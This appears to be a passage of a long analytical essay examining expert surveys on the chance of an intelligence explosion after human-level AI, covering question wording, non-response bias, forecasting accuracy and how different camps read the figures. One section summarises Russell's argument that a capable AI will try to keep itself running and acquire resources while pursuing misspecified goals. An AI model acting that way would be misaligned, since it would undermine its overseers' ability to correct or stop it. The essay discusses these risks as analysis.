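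Grace's arguments concern extinction, but the first two apply at least as well to the two-year gap question, where the median was twice as high. They are evidence against the idea that respondents were rounding up, but weaker evidence against the possibility that people have no stable estimate, and sincerely write 10% when thinking in percentages and 1 in 10,000 when thinking about lightning. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, the effect has been seen only once, and that the lower answers might not be more reliable. She and her colleagues also suggest that AI researchers' training in quantitative work may protect them from the effect. I doubt this, because a change of wording in their survey of AI researchers moved the median chance at twenty years from 10% to 0.01%.

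The problem is more serious for the quarter of the 2016 respondents whose two-year answer was 1% or less. Some may have meant one in a hundred and others one in a million. Grace thinks it quite possible that many answers of 0% and 1% were meant as tiny fractions. This would not change the median, but it is unclear whether the most sceptical quarter thought a fast takeoff unlikely or practically impossible.

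### Assuming that HLMI exists

Both gap questions require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, but don't specify how it will come to exist. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 30% chance of arriving through a sudden breakthrough and a 70% chance through decades of gradual work. She gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI in the first case and 5% in the second. Her answer should be 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%.

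Hardly anyone does this calculation while filling in a twelve-minute questionnaire. A researcher who pictures only the likelier route to HLMI will write 5%, while one who pictures the breakthrough more vividly may write 50%, so two people with identical beliefs could give answers that differ by a factor of ten. A researcher could also forget the condition and report the chance that both HLMI and superintelligence will happen, which would make her answer too low.

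Some respondents had trouble with simpler questions about probability. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues discarded date answers from about 200 people, roughly 7% of those who gave any, because the chance of an event fell as the period got longer. This is impossible, since an event that happens within ten years also happens within twenty. In some other answers the chances added up to 100%, which suggests that a few people treated "within ten years" and "within twenty years" as separate outcomes. The gap question has the same structure, and a person who made this mistake would report too low a figure for thirty years. However, Grace and colleagues excluded no answers to the explosion questions and write that none were invalid, so the confusion may have been rarer there.

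### The designers' defence

Müller and Bostrom kept their questionnaire short and its choices simple to get many replies, and they phrased their questions so that readers could compare the answers with earlier polls. More exact definitions would have needed long explanations, which they thought would put off some groups more than others. Ingrid's case shows the drawback of this choice, but a survey completed only by patient enthusiasts would also be biased.

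AI Impacts asked the same question in several ways. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the framing of the questions and AI Impacts' sources of funding had biased a later survey towards alarm. In her 2025 reply, Grace wrote that the team had tested its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each one meant. The team kept the different versions because earlier results had been sensitive to wording, and it pointed out this sensitivity when it published the results. Grace also listed the inconsistency of experts' predictions across versions among the survey's most serious weaknesses.

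The reply is convincing about the extinction questions. AI Impacts asked about that risk in four slightly different ways in 2023, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. Wording therefore doesn't always change the answers much, and its huge effects in the date questions may not be typical. But AI Impacts asked the gap question in only one way, so there is no similar evidence that the 10% and 50% medians would stay about the same with different wording.

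Surveying more people would not solve the problem. In a large sample, guesses that are too high and too low tend to average out, but wording that biases everyone in the same direction still skews the result. This bias does less harm to comparisons between years, because if it was roughly the same size in 2016 and 2023, it would barely affect the measured change. The finding that opinions about the gap hardly moved is therefore more reliable than any of the figures.

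## Who answered, who did not, and how well they forecast

The results also depend on who took part. In all three surveys, most of the people invited did not answer. The AGI group was the only group in which a majority replied.

| Survey or group | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller–Bostrom: AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Müller–Bostrom: PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Müller–Bostrom: TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
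| Müller–Bostrom: EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| Müller–Bostrom: all four groups | about 549 | 170 | 31% |
| Etzioni poll | 193 | 80 | 41% |
| 2016 AI Impacts survey | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |

These rates are not unusual. In their paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys that invited more people tended to have lower rates. AI Impacts mentions another large survey of AI researchers that got only 4%. But a typical response rate doesn't rule out bias, since the other surveys may have been biased too.

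### When a low response rate does harm

A low response rate distorts a survey's result only if people with different opinions reply at different rates. Suppose 290 of 1,000 researchers accept the argument for an intelligence explosion, and 21% of them and 21% of the rest reply. The survey then receives 210 replies, 61 of them from people who accept the argument. That is 29%, the same share as among all 1,000 researchers.

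Now suppose only 205 of the 1,000 accept the argument, but 30% of them reply, compared with 19% of the others, because the subject interests them more. About 62 replies come from people who accept the argument and 151 from people who don't. The true figure is 20.5%, but the response rate is still 21% and the survey still reports 29%, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the replies.

The error in a survey percentage equals the non-response rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and non-respondents. In the second case, 29% of respondents and 18% of non-respondents accept the argument. Multiplying this difference of about 11 points by the 79% who did not reply gives an error of 8 to 9 points. If 90% had replied, the same difference would have caused an error of about one point.

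### How wrong the figures could be

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 29% of respondents rated the argument for an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely to be correct. Only 232 people answered that question, but AI Impacts had chosen them at random, so the figure should be about right for all 352 respondents, which makes roughly 102 people. Another 1,282 people were contacted but did not respond. The share of everyone contacted who held this view could therefore be anywhere from 6% (102 of 1,634), if no nonrespondents held it, to 85% (1,384 of 1,634), if all of them did.

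In the Etzioni poll, 20 Fellows answered "never" and 113 did not respond. By the same calculation, the share of all 193 Fellows who held that view could be anywhere from 10% to 69%. Etzioni's main figure was the 92.5% of respondents who chose "more than 25 years" or "never". Among all 193, that share could be anywhere from 38% to 97%, so the poll does not prove that most of the Fellows who received it held this view.

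If more than half of a group did not answer, the missing answers could put the median anywhere between 0% and 100%. This applies to the gap question in the AI Impacts survey and to every Müller–Bostrom group except AGI. In the AGI group, 39 of 111 answers are missing, so the median for the whole group must lie between the 17th and the 56th of the 72 known answers, counting from the lowest.

Such extremes are implausible. For the figure to be as low as 6%, all 1,282 non-respondents would have to doubt the argument, although almost three in ten respondents found it likely. Opinion would then have determined nearly every decision about whether to reply. But people also ignore emails because of deadlines or holidays, and some never see them. In 2023, 8% of AI Impacts' emails bounced or failed. Still, nobody knows what the 1,282 thought, so the extremes remain possible.

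Under more moderate assumptions, the share of everyone contacted who accept the argument would be about 18% if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to accept it, and about 40% if they were one and a half times as likely. A majority would accept it only if at least 56% of non-respondents did, almost twice the share among respondents.

The two-year median of 10% for superintelligence would also change little unless non-respondents held very different views from respondents. A quarter of the respondents gave 25% or more. To raise the overall median to 25%, about 57% of the non-respondents would have to do the same. Lowering it to 1% would take an equally large difference in the other direction. A moderate bias could move the median to 5% or 15%, but researchers as a group would still doubt a fast takeoff.

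### Dreyfus's refusal and the 28 reminders

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would be less inclined to answer. One clear example was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had published a book-length critique of AI in 1972 and was a keynote speaker at the 2011 PT-AI conference. He told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI, and that merely drawing up the questions was biased and a waste of time.

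Dreyfus didn't answer because of his opinion, and this kind of non-response can bias a survey. If all 45 non-respondents in the PT-AI group had agreed with him and would have entered 0% for both parts of the gap question, the group's true medians would be zero instead of 10% and 60%. But some of the 45 probably had other reasons. About 15 of the people invited had come to Thessaloniki for a workshop on the web and philosophy, and Müller and Bostrom report that a number of the non-respondents were from that workshop. They may have thought the questionnaire was not meant for them. It is also unclear what Dreyfus would have answered if he had assumed, as the gap question required, that HLMI already existed.

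To find out more, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100. The two from TOP100 gave HLMI an even chance by 2025 on average, 25 years earlier than their group's median. The one from PT-AI gave a date later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. (The published differences from the median and the mean imply two different years for this person, 2103 and 2083, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

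Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but warned that the sample was too small for confidence. The warning deserves more weight than the finding, because even if non-respondents held the same opinions as respondents, two of them picked at random would both give dates earlier than the median about one time in four. The people who answered a personal email were also probably less hostile to questionnaires than the 25 of 28 who ignored it. And Müller and Bostrom compared only the dates for HLMI, so we can't learn from their check whether non-respondents would have answered the gap question differently.

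Differences between the four groups give some reason to suspect that enthusiasts were more likely to reply. The AGI group had by far the highest response rate and thirty-year median. Walsh noticed that its members were eager to complete the survey and suspected that they were predisposed to expect HLMI early. They also knew Müller and Bostrom, which alone could explain the high response rate. But if enthusiasm made some groups more likely to reply, it may also have had that effect on some people within each group, and all four medians would then be too high.

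### What AI Impacts did about it

AI Impacts tried to prevent the problem by not mentioning the survey's content or goals in the invitation, so that people couldn't decline because they found the questions biased. The survey was also short, confidential and paid, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part.

Grace and colleagues then looked up public information about 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 researchers who had not responded. They report only 352 respondents elsewhere and don't explain the difference. The extra respondents may have started the survey without finishing it.

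| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Average number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |

Non-respondents had spent 29% longer in the field than respondents, had 65% more citations, and were almost twice as likely to be women. Chance would rarely produce differences this large in samples of this size. Only the regional differences could easily be due to chance. Grace and colleagues call the differences small, but it is hard to agree about those in experience, citations and gender.

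These characteristics matter only if people who have them hold different opinions. Grace and colleagues tested this for the date of HLMI and found no clear effect of seniority, citations or gender. They estimated that one standard deviation more seniority goes with about 10% more years until HLMI, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 15% fewer to 42% more. Judging by their test of the two samples, non-respondents were only about 0.3 standard deviations more senior than respondents. Even if the effect were 42%, non-respondents would have given dates about 11% further away, or 44 years instead of 40.

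Region had a much larger effect. Other things being equal, researchers with a first degree from North America put HLMI almost three times as far away as those with a first degree from Asia. The respondents included slightly too many of the first group and too few of the second, so the survey's dates may be a little too late. Grace and colleagues are therefore wrong that the differences between respondents and non-respondents are small, but their conclusion that these characteristics did not cause a large bias is probably right for the dates.

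We can be less sure that nonresponse did not bias the answers to the explosion questions, because the paper does not test whether seniority or citations predict those answers. A professor who remembers earlier disappointments in AI might give the same date for HLMI as a doctoral student but be much more doubtful that an explosion would follow. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out bias from things they did not measure. Two researchers of the same age, country and citation count can still disagree about an intelligence explosion.

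### Checks in the later surveys

The response rate fell to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, although AI Impacts was by then paying each participant $50. For 2023, Grace and colleagues again compared random samples of respondents (369 people) and non-respondents (589). People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Most of these characteristics had no clear connection with people's answers about HLMI.

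Prominent researchers were therefore underrepresented both times. The shortage of people from industry may matter more for the explosion questions than for others, because many of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research. They may know more about how well that automation works, but they may also have an interest in sounding optimistic about it.

The 2023 survey provides better evidence against the idea that enthusiasts filled the sample. Only 8% of respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10% had thought that much about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Even if everyone in that 10% gave higher answers than all the other respondents, removing them would only lower the median to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which would rarely change a rounded figure such as 10% by much.

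People did not leave in large numbers when they saw the questions. Of those who answered at least one, 95% finished. Another 492 people, about 15% of everyone who opened the survey, left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages.

Katja Grace also reports in AI Impacts' FAQ that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of such machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group. People with hardly any interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it, so this is good evidence against the idea that worried researchers produced the 5%. AI Impacts has not published the same comparison for the explosion questions.

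None of these checks would detect people like Dreyfus, who stay away because they think the whole subject is foolish. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands invited, only 12 used it, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research, such as drawing attention away from other problems. Grace thinks such refusals are probably rare but admits that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. One test she suggests is to pay some people much more than $50. If that persuaded many reluctant people to take part and their answers were similar to everyone else's, there would be much less reason to worry about bias.

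### A different sample

Another way to look for bias is to recruit people differently and see whether the answers change. Walsh did this for the date of HLMI in a 2017 survey, which he presented as being about which jobs machines might take over. Participants first classified 70 occupations as at risk or not, ten at a time, and were asked about HLMI only in the eighth and last question. Someone with strong opinions about superintelligence therefore had no special reason to take part.

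His experts gave later dates than Müller and Bostrom's for both an even chance and a 90% chance of HLMI. For a 90% chance, his AI researchers gave 2109 and his roboticists 2118, compared with 2075 in Müller and Bostrom's survey. His AI researchers' median for an even chance was 2061, the same year that the 2016 AI Impacts survey found by combining its respondents' forecasts. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, because the two groups of conference authors were recruited with different invitations. The exact match is partly luck, because the surveys defined HLMI differently.

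Walsh gives no response rate for the AI researchers in his survey, and he kept sending questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied. The majority who did not reply could differ from those who did in the same way as in the other surveys. Still, his results make it likely that Müller and Bostrom got early dates partly because of the groups they chose to survey.

### How much respondents knew about the subject

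Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would show only what they think, and they could be wrong. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 33% of those asked had thought little or very little about when HLMI would be developed, 28% a moderate amount, and 39% a lot or a great deal. On a scale from 0 to 9, Müller and Bostrom's respondents rated their own expertise at 5.85 on average for the survey's questions and 6.26 for technical AI work.

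The 33% figure reduces the concern that enthusiasts skewed the results, but it also weakens the case for relying on the answers as expert judgement. In the AGI group, enthusiasm was a greater concern, but there was more reason to treat the answers as expert judgement.

Answering a gap question also takes more than knowing how to train a neural network. Economists and historians of technology might know more than the typical machine-learning author about other influences on the speed of progress, such as how quickly factories could produce chips.

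Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents were experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Their 2016 paper cites a long-term study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. They also give two reasons for optimism about experts' forecasts. Progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been surprisingly regular over long periods, so experts may be able to extend the trends. The average of many guesses is also often much better than a typical single guess.

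The first reason applies much better to the date of HLMI than to what comes afterwards. An intelligence explosion would break the trend, so someone who forecasts by extending the trend will give a fast takeoff a low probability even if they know nothing about whether AI systems could improve themselves. Averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share. Most respondents also lacked long experience of how technology develops. Their median career was six years, a fifth of the longer period in the gap question.

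Some evidence suggests that people's answers reflected a consistent view of the future. In Walsh's survey, people who expected HLMI later also tended to think that fewer occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. But a consistent view can still be wrong, so people's past forecasts are a better test of their accuracy.

### The mathematics milestones

The 2016 respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, two of them in mathematics. One was to perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The median forecast of the 45 people asked was 33.8 years, or about 2050. The other was to "routinely and autonomously" devise and prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The median forecast of the 31 people asked was 43.4 years, or about 2059.

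By October 2026, ten years after the survey, AI systems had probably passed the first milestone and were at or close to the second. QbitAI reported in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, many at research level. A system that can solve those problems can very likely match the best undergraduates. In October, OpenAI (2026) published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI Progress in Mathematics*. Many contain proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have had little time to judge how many of the manuscripts belong in a top journal, or how far the model itself chose what to prove.

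The typical respondent therefore expected the Putnam milestone at least 24 years too late, and seems likely to have been wrong about publishable theorems by even more. In October 2023, shortly before AI proved such theorems, researchers still expected this to take another 22 years, according to Grace and colleagues.

These two examples stand out because the errors were so large, and they don't show that AI researchers always expect things too late. In 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in 5.6 years, or around the beginning of 2022, but researchers surveyed in 2023 still gave dates in the future. Of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 answers, 15 had moved later by 2022 and 2023 and 3 had moved earlier. This comparison is unreliable, because the later surveys included milestones that AI might already have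 reached. Respondents couldn't give a date in the past, so a milestone that AI reached on time in 2020 could appear to have moved later in the 2023 survey.

A fairer test would use all 32 milestones. In 2016 respondents gave 20 of them at least an even chance within ten years, so anyone willing to judge AI against each description could now count how many were met. A median date of 2050 for the Putnam milestone leaves some chance of a much earlier date, and one or two surprises are normal in a list of 32.

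Even a complete score would test the answers to the gap question only very weakly. Nobody can check those answers yet, because they are about what will happen after HLMI, which did not exist by October 2026. The errors about mathematics also don't show which way the gap answers might be wrong. If researchers underestimate how fast AI masters difficult intellectual work, the probability they gave to superintelligence within two years of HLMI may be too low. But if machines can excel at mathematics long before they can do everything else, the last few professions could take longer than expected, and so could superintelligence as AI Impacts defined it.

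The mathematics results cast doubt on how respondents expected HLMI to arrive. In 2016 they expected AI to prove publishable theorems after about 43 years and to reach HLMI after about 45, so machines would match research mathematicians and take over every other kind of work at almost the same time. Instead, AI has reached that level in mathematics far ahead of other work. If AI passes human ability in one field decades before another, much of the change respondents were trying to predict could happen before HLMI, as in Ingrid's forecast.

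### Research by AI systems in 2026

The feedback loop can begin before HLMI, so evidence from 2026 may be more relevant than the milestones. *When AI Builds Itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings. *Research Acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers.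 The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. It is also not clear that more automation has made progress faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of AI ability, and in September 2026 it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose by about 16 points a year, which is hardly different. A steady rise could hide some acceleration, because the points may not all be equally hard to gain. The argument that AI Impacts put to researchers in 2016 begins when AI systems do nearly all research and development. Claude was leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own estimate, so the five years in which the argument predicts a tenfold speed-up have not yet begun.

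## How different camps read the same figures

Some readers took the surveys as expert support for worrying about superintelligence, while others, often citing the same numbers, concluded that experts dismissed the idea.

### Bostrom's later dates and faster step

Bostrom's book includes the pooled medians from his survey with Müller, among them the 10% and 75% from the gap question. Grace (2014) lists the same medians in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, her notes for an online group reading the book.

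Bostrom disagreed with these medians. In a passage that Grace quoted for the group, he called a 10% chance of still having no HLMI by 2075, or even 2100, too low. But he expected the step from HLMI to superintelligence to go quickly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares progress in AI to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" and is "likely to swoosh right by". He doesn't say how many years this would take. If he meant two, he put the chance of superintelligence within that time above 50%, while the median respondent put it at 10%. If he meant thirty, he agreed with the pooled median. The image suggests a much shorter gap than thirty years, although later in the book he allows for a slow takeoff.

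Grace asked the group whether Bostrom should trust his own opinion over the combined judgement of so many experts. Bostrom wrote that small samples, selection biases and the unreliability of such opinions "do not let us draw any strong conclusion". He also thought people should examine an intelligence explosion with the "utmost seriousness" even if its probability were only "moderately small". A median of 10% is enough for that argument if the consequences would be as grave as he believed, but it does not support his stronger claim that AI will probably move quickly past human level.

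### When 10% counts as a no

Grace and her co-authors took the two-year medians from the 2016 survey to mean that researchers saw explosive progress as "possible but improbable". Other readers left out the "possible". BioEdge asked what experts thought of malign superintelligence and, based on the Etzioni poll, answered "Not much". On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander suggested that the two-year figure was low because researchers might find the argument for an explosion sound but believe that "in the end it's not going to happen".

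The median respondent, at 10%, did not reject the possibility. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. Only the lowest quarter of the 2016 answers, at 1% or less, comes close to a rejection. The two-year limit also excludes some very rapid change, so a low answer need not mean scepticism. A researcher who was certain that superintelligence would arrive five years after HLMI would have answered 0%.

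A reader who wants a forecast can fairly summarise 10% as "probably not", but one who is deciding whether to prepare also has to weigh the damage preparation could prevent against its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fast takeoff would do $1,000 billion of damage and that $10 billion of preparation would prevent a fifth of it. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, preparing saves 0.1 × $200 billion, or $20 billion, on average, which is twice what it costs. At 5%, the TOP100 group's median, the saving equals the cost. At 1%, the saving is only $2 billion, so preparing costs more than it saves. Two people can therefore agree that a fast takeoff probably won't happen and still disagree about whether 10% is a reason to act.

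A sceptic can use this method and reach the opposite answer. If nobody yet knows what the machines will be like, early preparation might prevent only a fiftieth of the damage, and it would then save $2 billion even at 10%. The survey figure also assumes that HLMI exists, so someone who gave HLMI an even chance of arriving while the preparations were still useful would have to halve every saving. The gap question covers neither the size of the damage nor the value of early work, so its results can't settle this disagreement.

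People could also use the same calculation to justify spending on almost any imagined disaster, because even a one-in-a-million chance would be enough if the damage were large enough. This objection gives those who want action a reason to cite researchers who put the chance at 10%, although doubts remain about how literally respondents meant their small percentages.

### Alexander's two readings

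In 2015, several articles presented fear of superintelligence as a worry of outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. *Popular Science* wrote that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". Alexander replied in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) by listing prominent researchers who took the risk or the prospect of a singularity seriously. He also cited the Müller–Bostrom survey, writing that on average "75% believe" superintelligence will follow human-level AI within thirty years.

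That turns a probability into a share of people. The median respondent gave superintelligence a 75% chance, so at least half of the respondents thought it more likely than not, but Müller and Bostrom did not publish the exact share. At least one other reader had trouble with these figures. In an online discussion of *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, *Reason* magazine's review of Bostrom's book, a commenter thought someone had misunderstood the survey and explained that half of the researchers had given HLMI a 10% chance by 2022. Applied to the figure for a two-year gap, Alexander's mistake would make a fast takeoff look like a fringe belief held by one researcher in ten.

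Alexander's main point did not depend on the 75%, because his list was enough to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried. But the people on the list had different views on what would follow human-level AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, foresaw an intelligence explosion within a few decades if trends continued. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, thought that simulated minds running on ever faster computers would bring a speed explosion, "but not necessarily" an intelligence explosion. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected things to "get really crazy" at some point after human-level AI but was unsure about a singularity. These four might have given very different answers to a question about a two-year gap.

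Alexander returned to the subject in 2017, when Grace and her colleagues released the AI Impacts results. (He disclosed that he was in a relationship with Grace.) He focused on three findings. Half of the researchers gave HLMI at least a 10% chance within ten years. About 40% thought the explosion argument was more likely right than wrong, counting half of the "about even" group. And 70% accepted that Stuart Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem with the goals of advanced AI. Alexander multiplied the three shares to get 14%, his rough estimate of how many experts thought AI might be "soon, superintelligent, and hostile". But only 5% rated Russell's problem among the most important in the field. He wondered whether the others were like people who agree that they ought to give the money they spend on luxuries to the poor but don't.

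Alexander's 14% figure is unreliable. He multiplied the shares of researchers who held each of three opinions, which works only if the opinions are unrelated, and he acknowledged that he did not have the individual answers. Based on the shares alone, anywhere from 0% to 40% of researchers could hold all three. He also took the explosion argument to mean that AI would suddenly become vastly more intelligent than humans, but the argument concluded that technology would advance more than ten times faster.

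A researcher could consistently hold all three opinions. If they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and the explosion argument a 50% chance of being correct, the chance of both would be about 5%, even before allowing for the possibility that people solve Russell's problem in time. They could then reasonably choose to work on something else during that decade.

Alexander was also puzzled that the explosion argument got so much more support than the two-year gap question, since he thought the gap question described an explosion and the argument question merely used the term. But the argument question did not include the words "intelligence explosion", which were only a label in the paper's table of results. It described AI systems doing nearly all research and development. Alexander concluded that large minorities or small majorities accepted the arguments about risk, while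 very few saw an emergency, and this summary was more accurate than his arithmetic.

### Broad support, but for which argument?

Grace drew a more confident conclusion in her June 2017 post, reporting "broad support" among machine-learning researchers for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". She had wondered whether the researchers who voiced concern were a loud minority or spoke for many others, and she thought the survey results answered this question. Her evidence included the median 5% chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, and their answers to questions about Russell's argument, which AI Impacts had quoted to them.

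Russell is concerned that machines, conscious or not, may become very good at making decisions that achieve the goals people gave them. People find it very hard to state their values exactly, so those goals may differ from what they want. A sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

Russell adds that if a system controls *n* variables but its goal depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. He compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Suppose a machine that manages a factory can divide 100 hours of labour between making goods and checking them for faults. If its goal counts only the number of goods made, its best plan is to spend all 100 hours on production and none on checks. The owners also wanted safe products,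 but they left that out of the goal.

AI Impacts asked whether this argument points at an important problem, and how valuable working on it now is compared with other problems in the field. The table shows both sets of answers as Alexander reported them.

| Is it an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it now? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
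| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable as other problems | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

70% called the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% of them held both views. These views are compatible, because many respondents chose only "moderately important", and a moderately important problem can rank below others. Alexander suggested that respondents took the danger seriously but saw little point in working on it yet. Grace (2017) pointed out in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that someone who expects a disaster may think the situation is hopeless and therefore not support safety research.

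"Broad support" fairly describes how researchers received the premise that badly specified goals are a problem, but it fits the conclusions less well. In Grace and colleagues' paper, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. But only about 8% thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems. These results are consistent because research on AI risks covers much more than this one problem.

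Grace's claim also leaves out the argument for an intelligence explosion, which only 29% of respondents thought likely or quite likely to be correct. If 70% accepted Russell's problem, at least 41% accepted it without finding the explosion argument likely, assuming the random groups who answered each question were typical of all respondents. For readers who think of AI safety as Bostrom does, in terms of a rapid jump beyond human ability, a central premise lacked broad support.

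A researcher can doubt that an explosion will happen and still worry about machines with badly chosen goals. The factory machine makes its mistake without any feedback loop, and it need not improve or be cleverer than a human manager. If people gradually handed over banks and power grids to machines like it, badly chosen goals could do great harm even without an explosion. Another researcher might expect an explosion but think that the machines will do what people intend.

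How fast researchers expect AI to improve can affect how urgent they find Russell's problem, because faster progress leaves fewer chances to correct an error. If progress is slow, engineers can find a bad goal in a weak system and fix it before they build a stronger one. In an explosion, they might not get to correct even the first serious mistake. A researcher who expects slow progress can therefore agree that Russell's problem is important and leave it for later. This would explain why many respondents accepted the problem, few gave it priority, and only 29% found the explosion argument likely. The published totals can't show how many respondents reasoned this way.

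Researchers may not have realised how much they differed. Grace reports that more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, although their forecasts varied widely. A researcher who expects an explosion and one who finds the idea absurd could each believe that most colleagues agree with them.

### Scholars on doubt and selection

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, judged that most doubt about superintelligence was honest, but warned that companies could promote it to avoid regulation, as tobacco firms had promoted doubt about the harm of smoking. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), he argued that people should try to stop false claims from spreading, because they are hard to correct afterwards. His warning applies to anyone who reports a median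 of 10% as "experts reject the idea". But a company's motive for playing down a risk does not show that low estimates are wrong. The researchers who gave the two-year figures answered in confidence and had little to gain from a particular number.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) are more critical of Bostrom. They argue that "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to remake society, differ from sceptics mainly in their assumptions about history and technology. Singularitarians such as the writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based their forecasts on long-run patterns of accelerating progress. Fisher and Severini say that Bostrom rejected those arguments and used expert surveys instead, but that the experts had probably absorbed the same ideas. In their view, the surveys hid this influence and gave the forecasts "an air of scientific credibility".

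They cite the survey's low response rate and the selection of its respondents. This is a strong objection to the pooled thirty-year figure, which the AGI group's answers pushed up. It is much weaker against the two-year figure, which was low in all four groups and in the much broader 2016 survey.

Fisher and Severini's claim about where the experts got their ideas is harder to support. Müller and Bostrom did not ask respondents what had shaped their opinions. Fisher and Severini also cite Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who organised conferences on general AI, who observed in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of optimism like Kurzweil's. That fits poorly with the idea that Singularitarian thinking was pervasive in the field a few years later, though it may still have been common in the AGI group.

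Their broader argument helps explain why experts with similar technical knowledge answer gap questions so differently. In their account, growth feeds on itself if innovations come faster than bottlenecks, and progress stagnates if bottlenecks come faster. They cite work by economists suggesting that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so the world would have to double its research effort in that time just to keep the same pace. Experts who expect this to continue will doubt an explosion, while those who expect machines to multiply research effort far faster than that will not.

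### The interviews of 2025

Interviews can reveal assumptions like these that questionnaires usually miss. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 and published the results in 2026. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

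That number alone doesn't show that researchers had come round to Good's argument, because 16 of the 25 interviews included doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. At least 11 people must therefore have voiced such doubts while also calling the automation of AI research one of the gravest risks. Many saw it as a danger because it would speed up every other risk, a point that came up in 18 interviews. In 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Neither worry requires an explosion, since regulators would have half as long to respond to each advance even if automation only doubled the pace of AI research.

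Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. The rest disagreed mostly about how difficult it would be. Researchers at the leading companies tended to see a fairly clear path, in which systems good at writing code gradually take over the whole research process. Academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven participants mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good research ideas, which they often thought would be harder to automate. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

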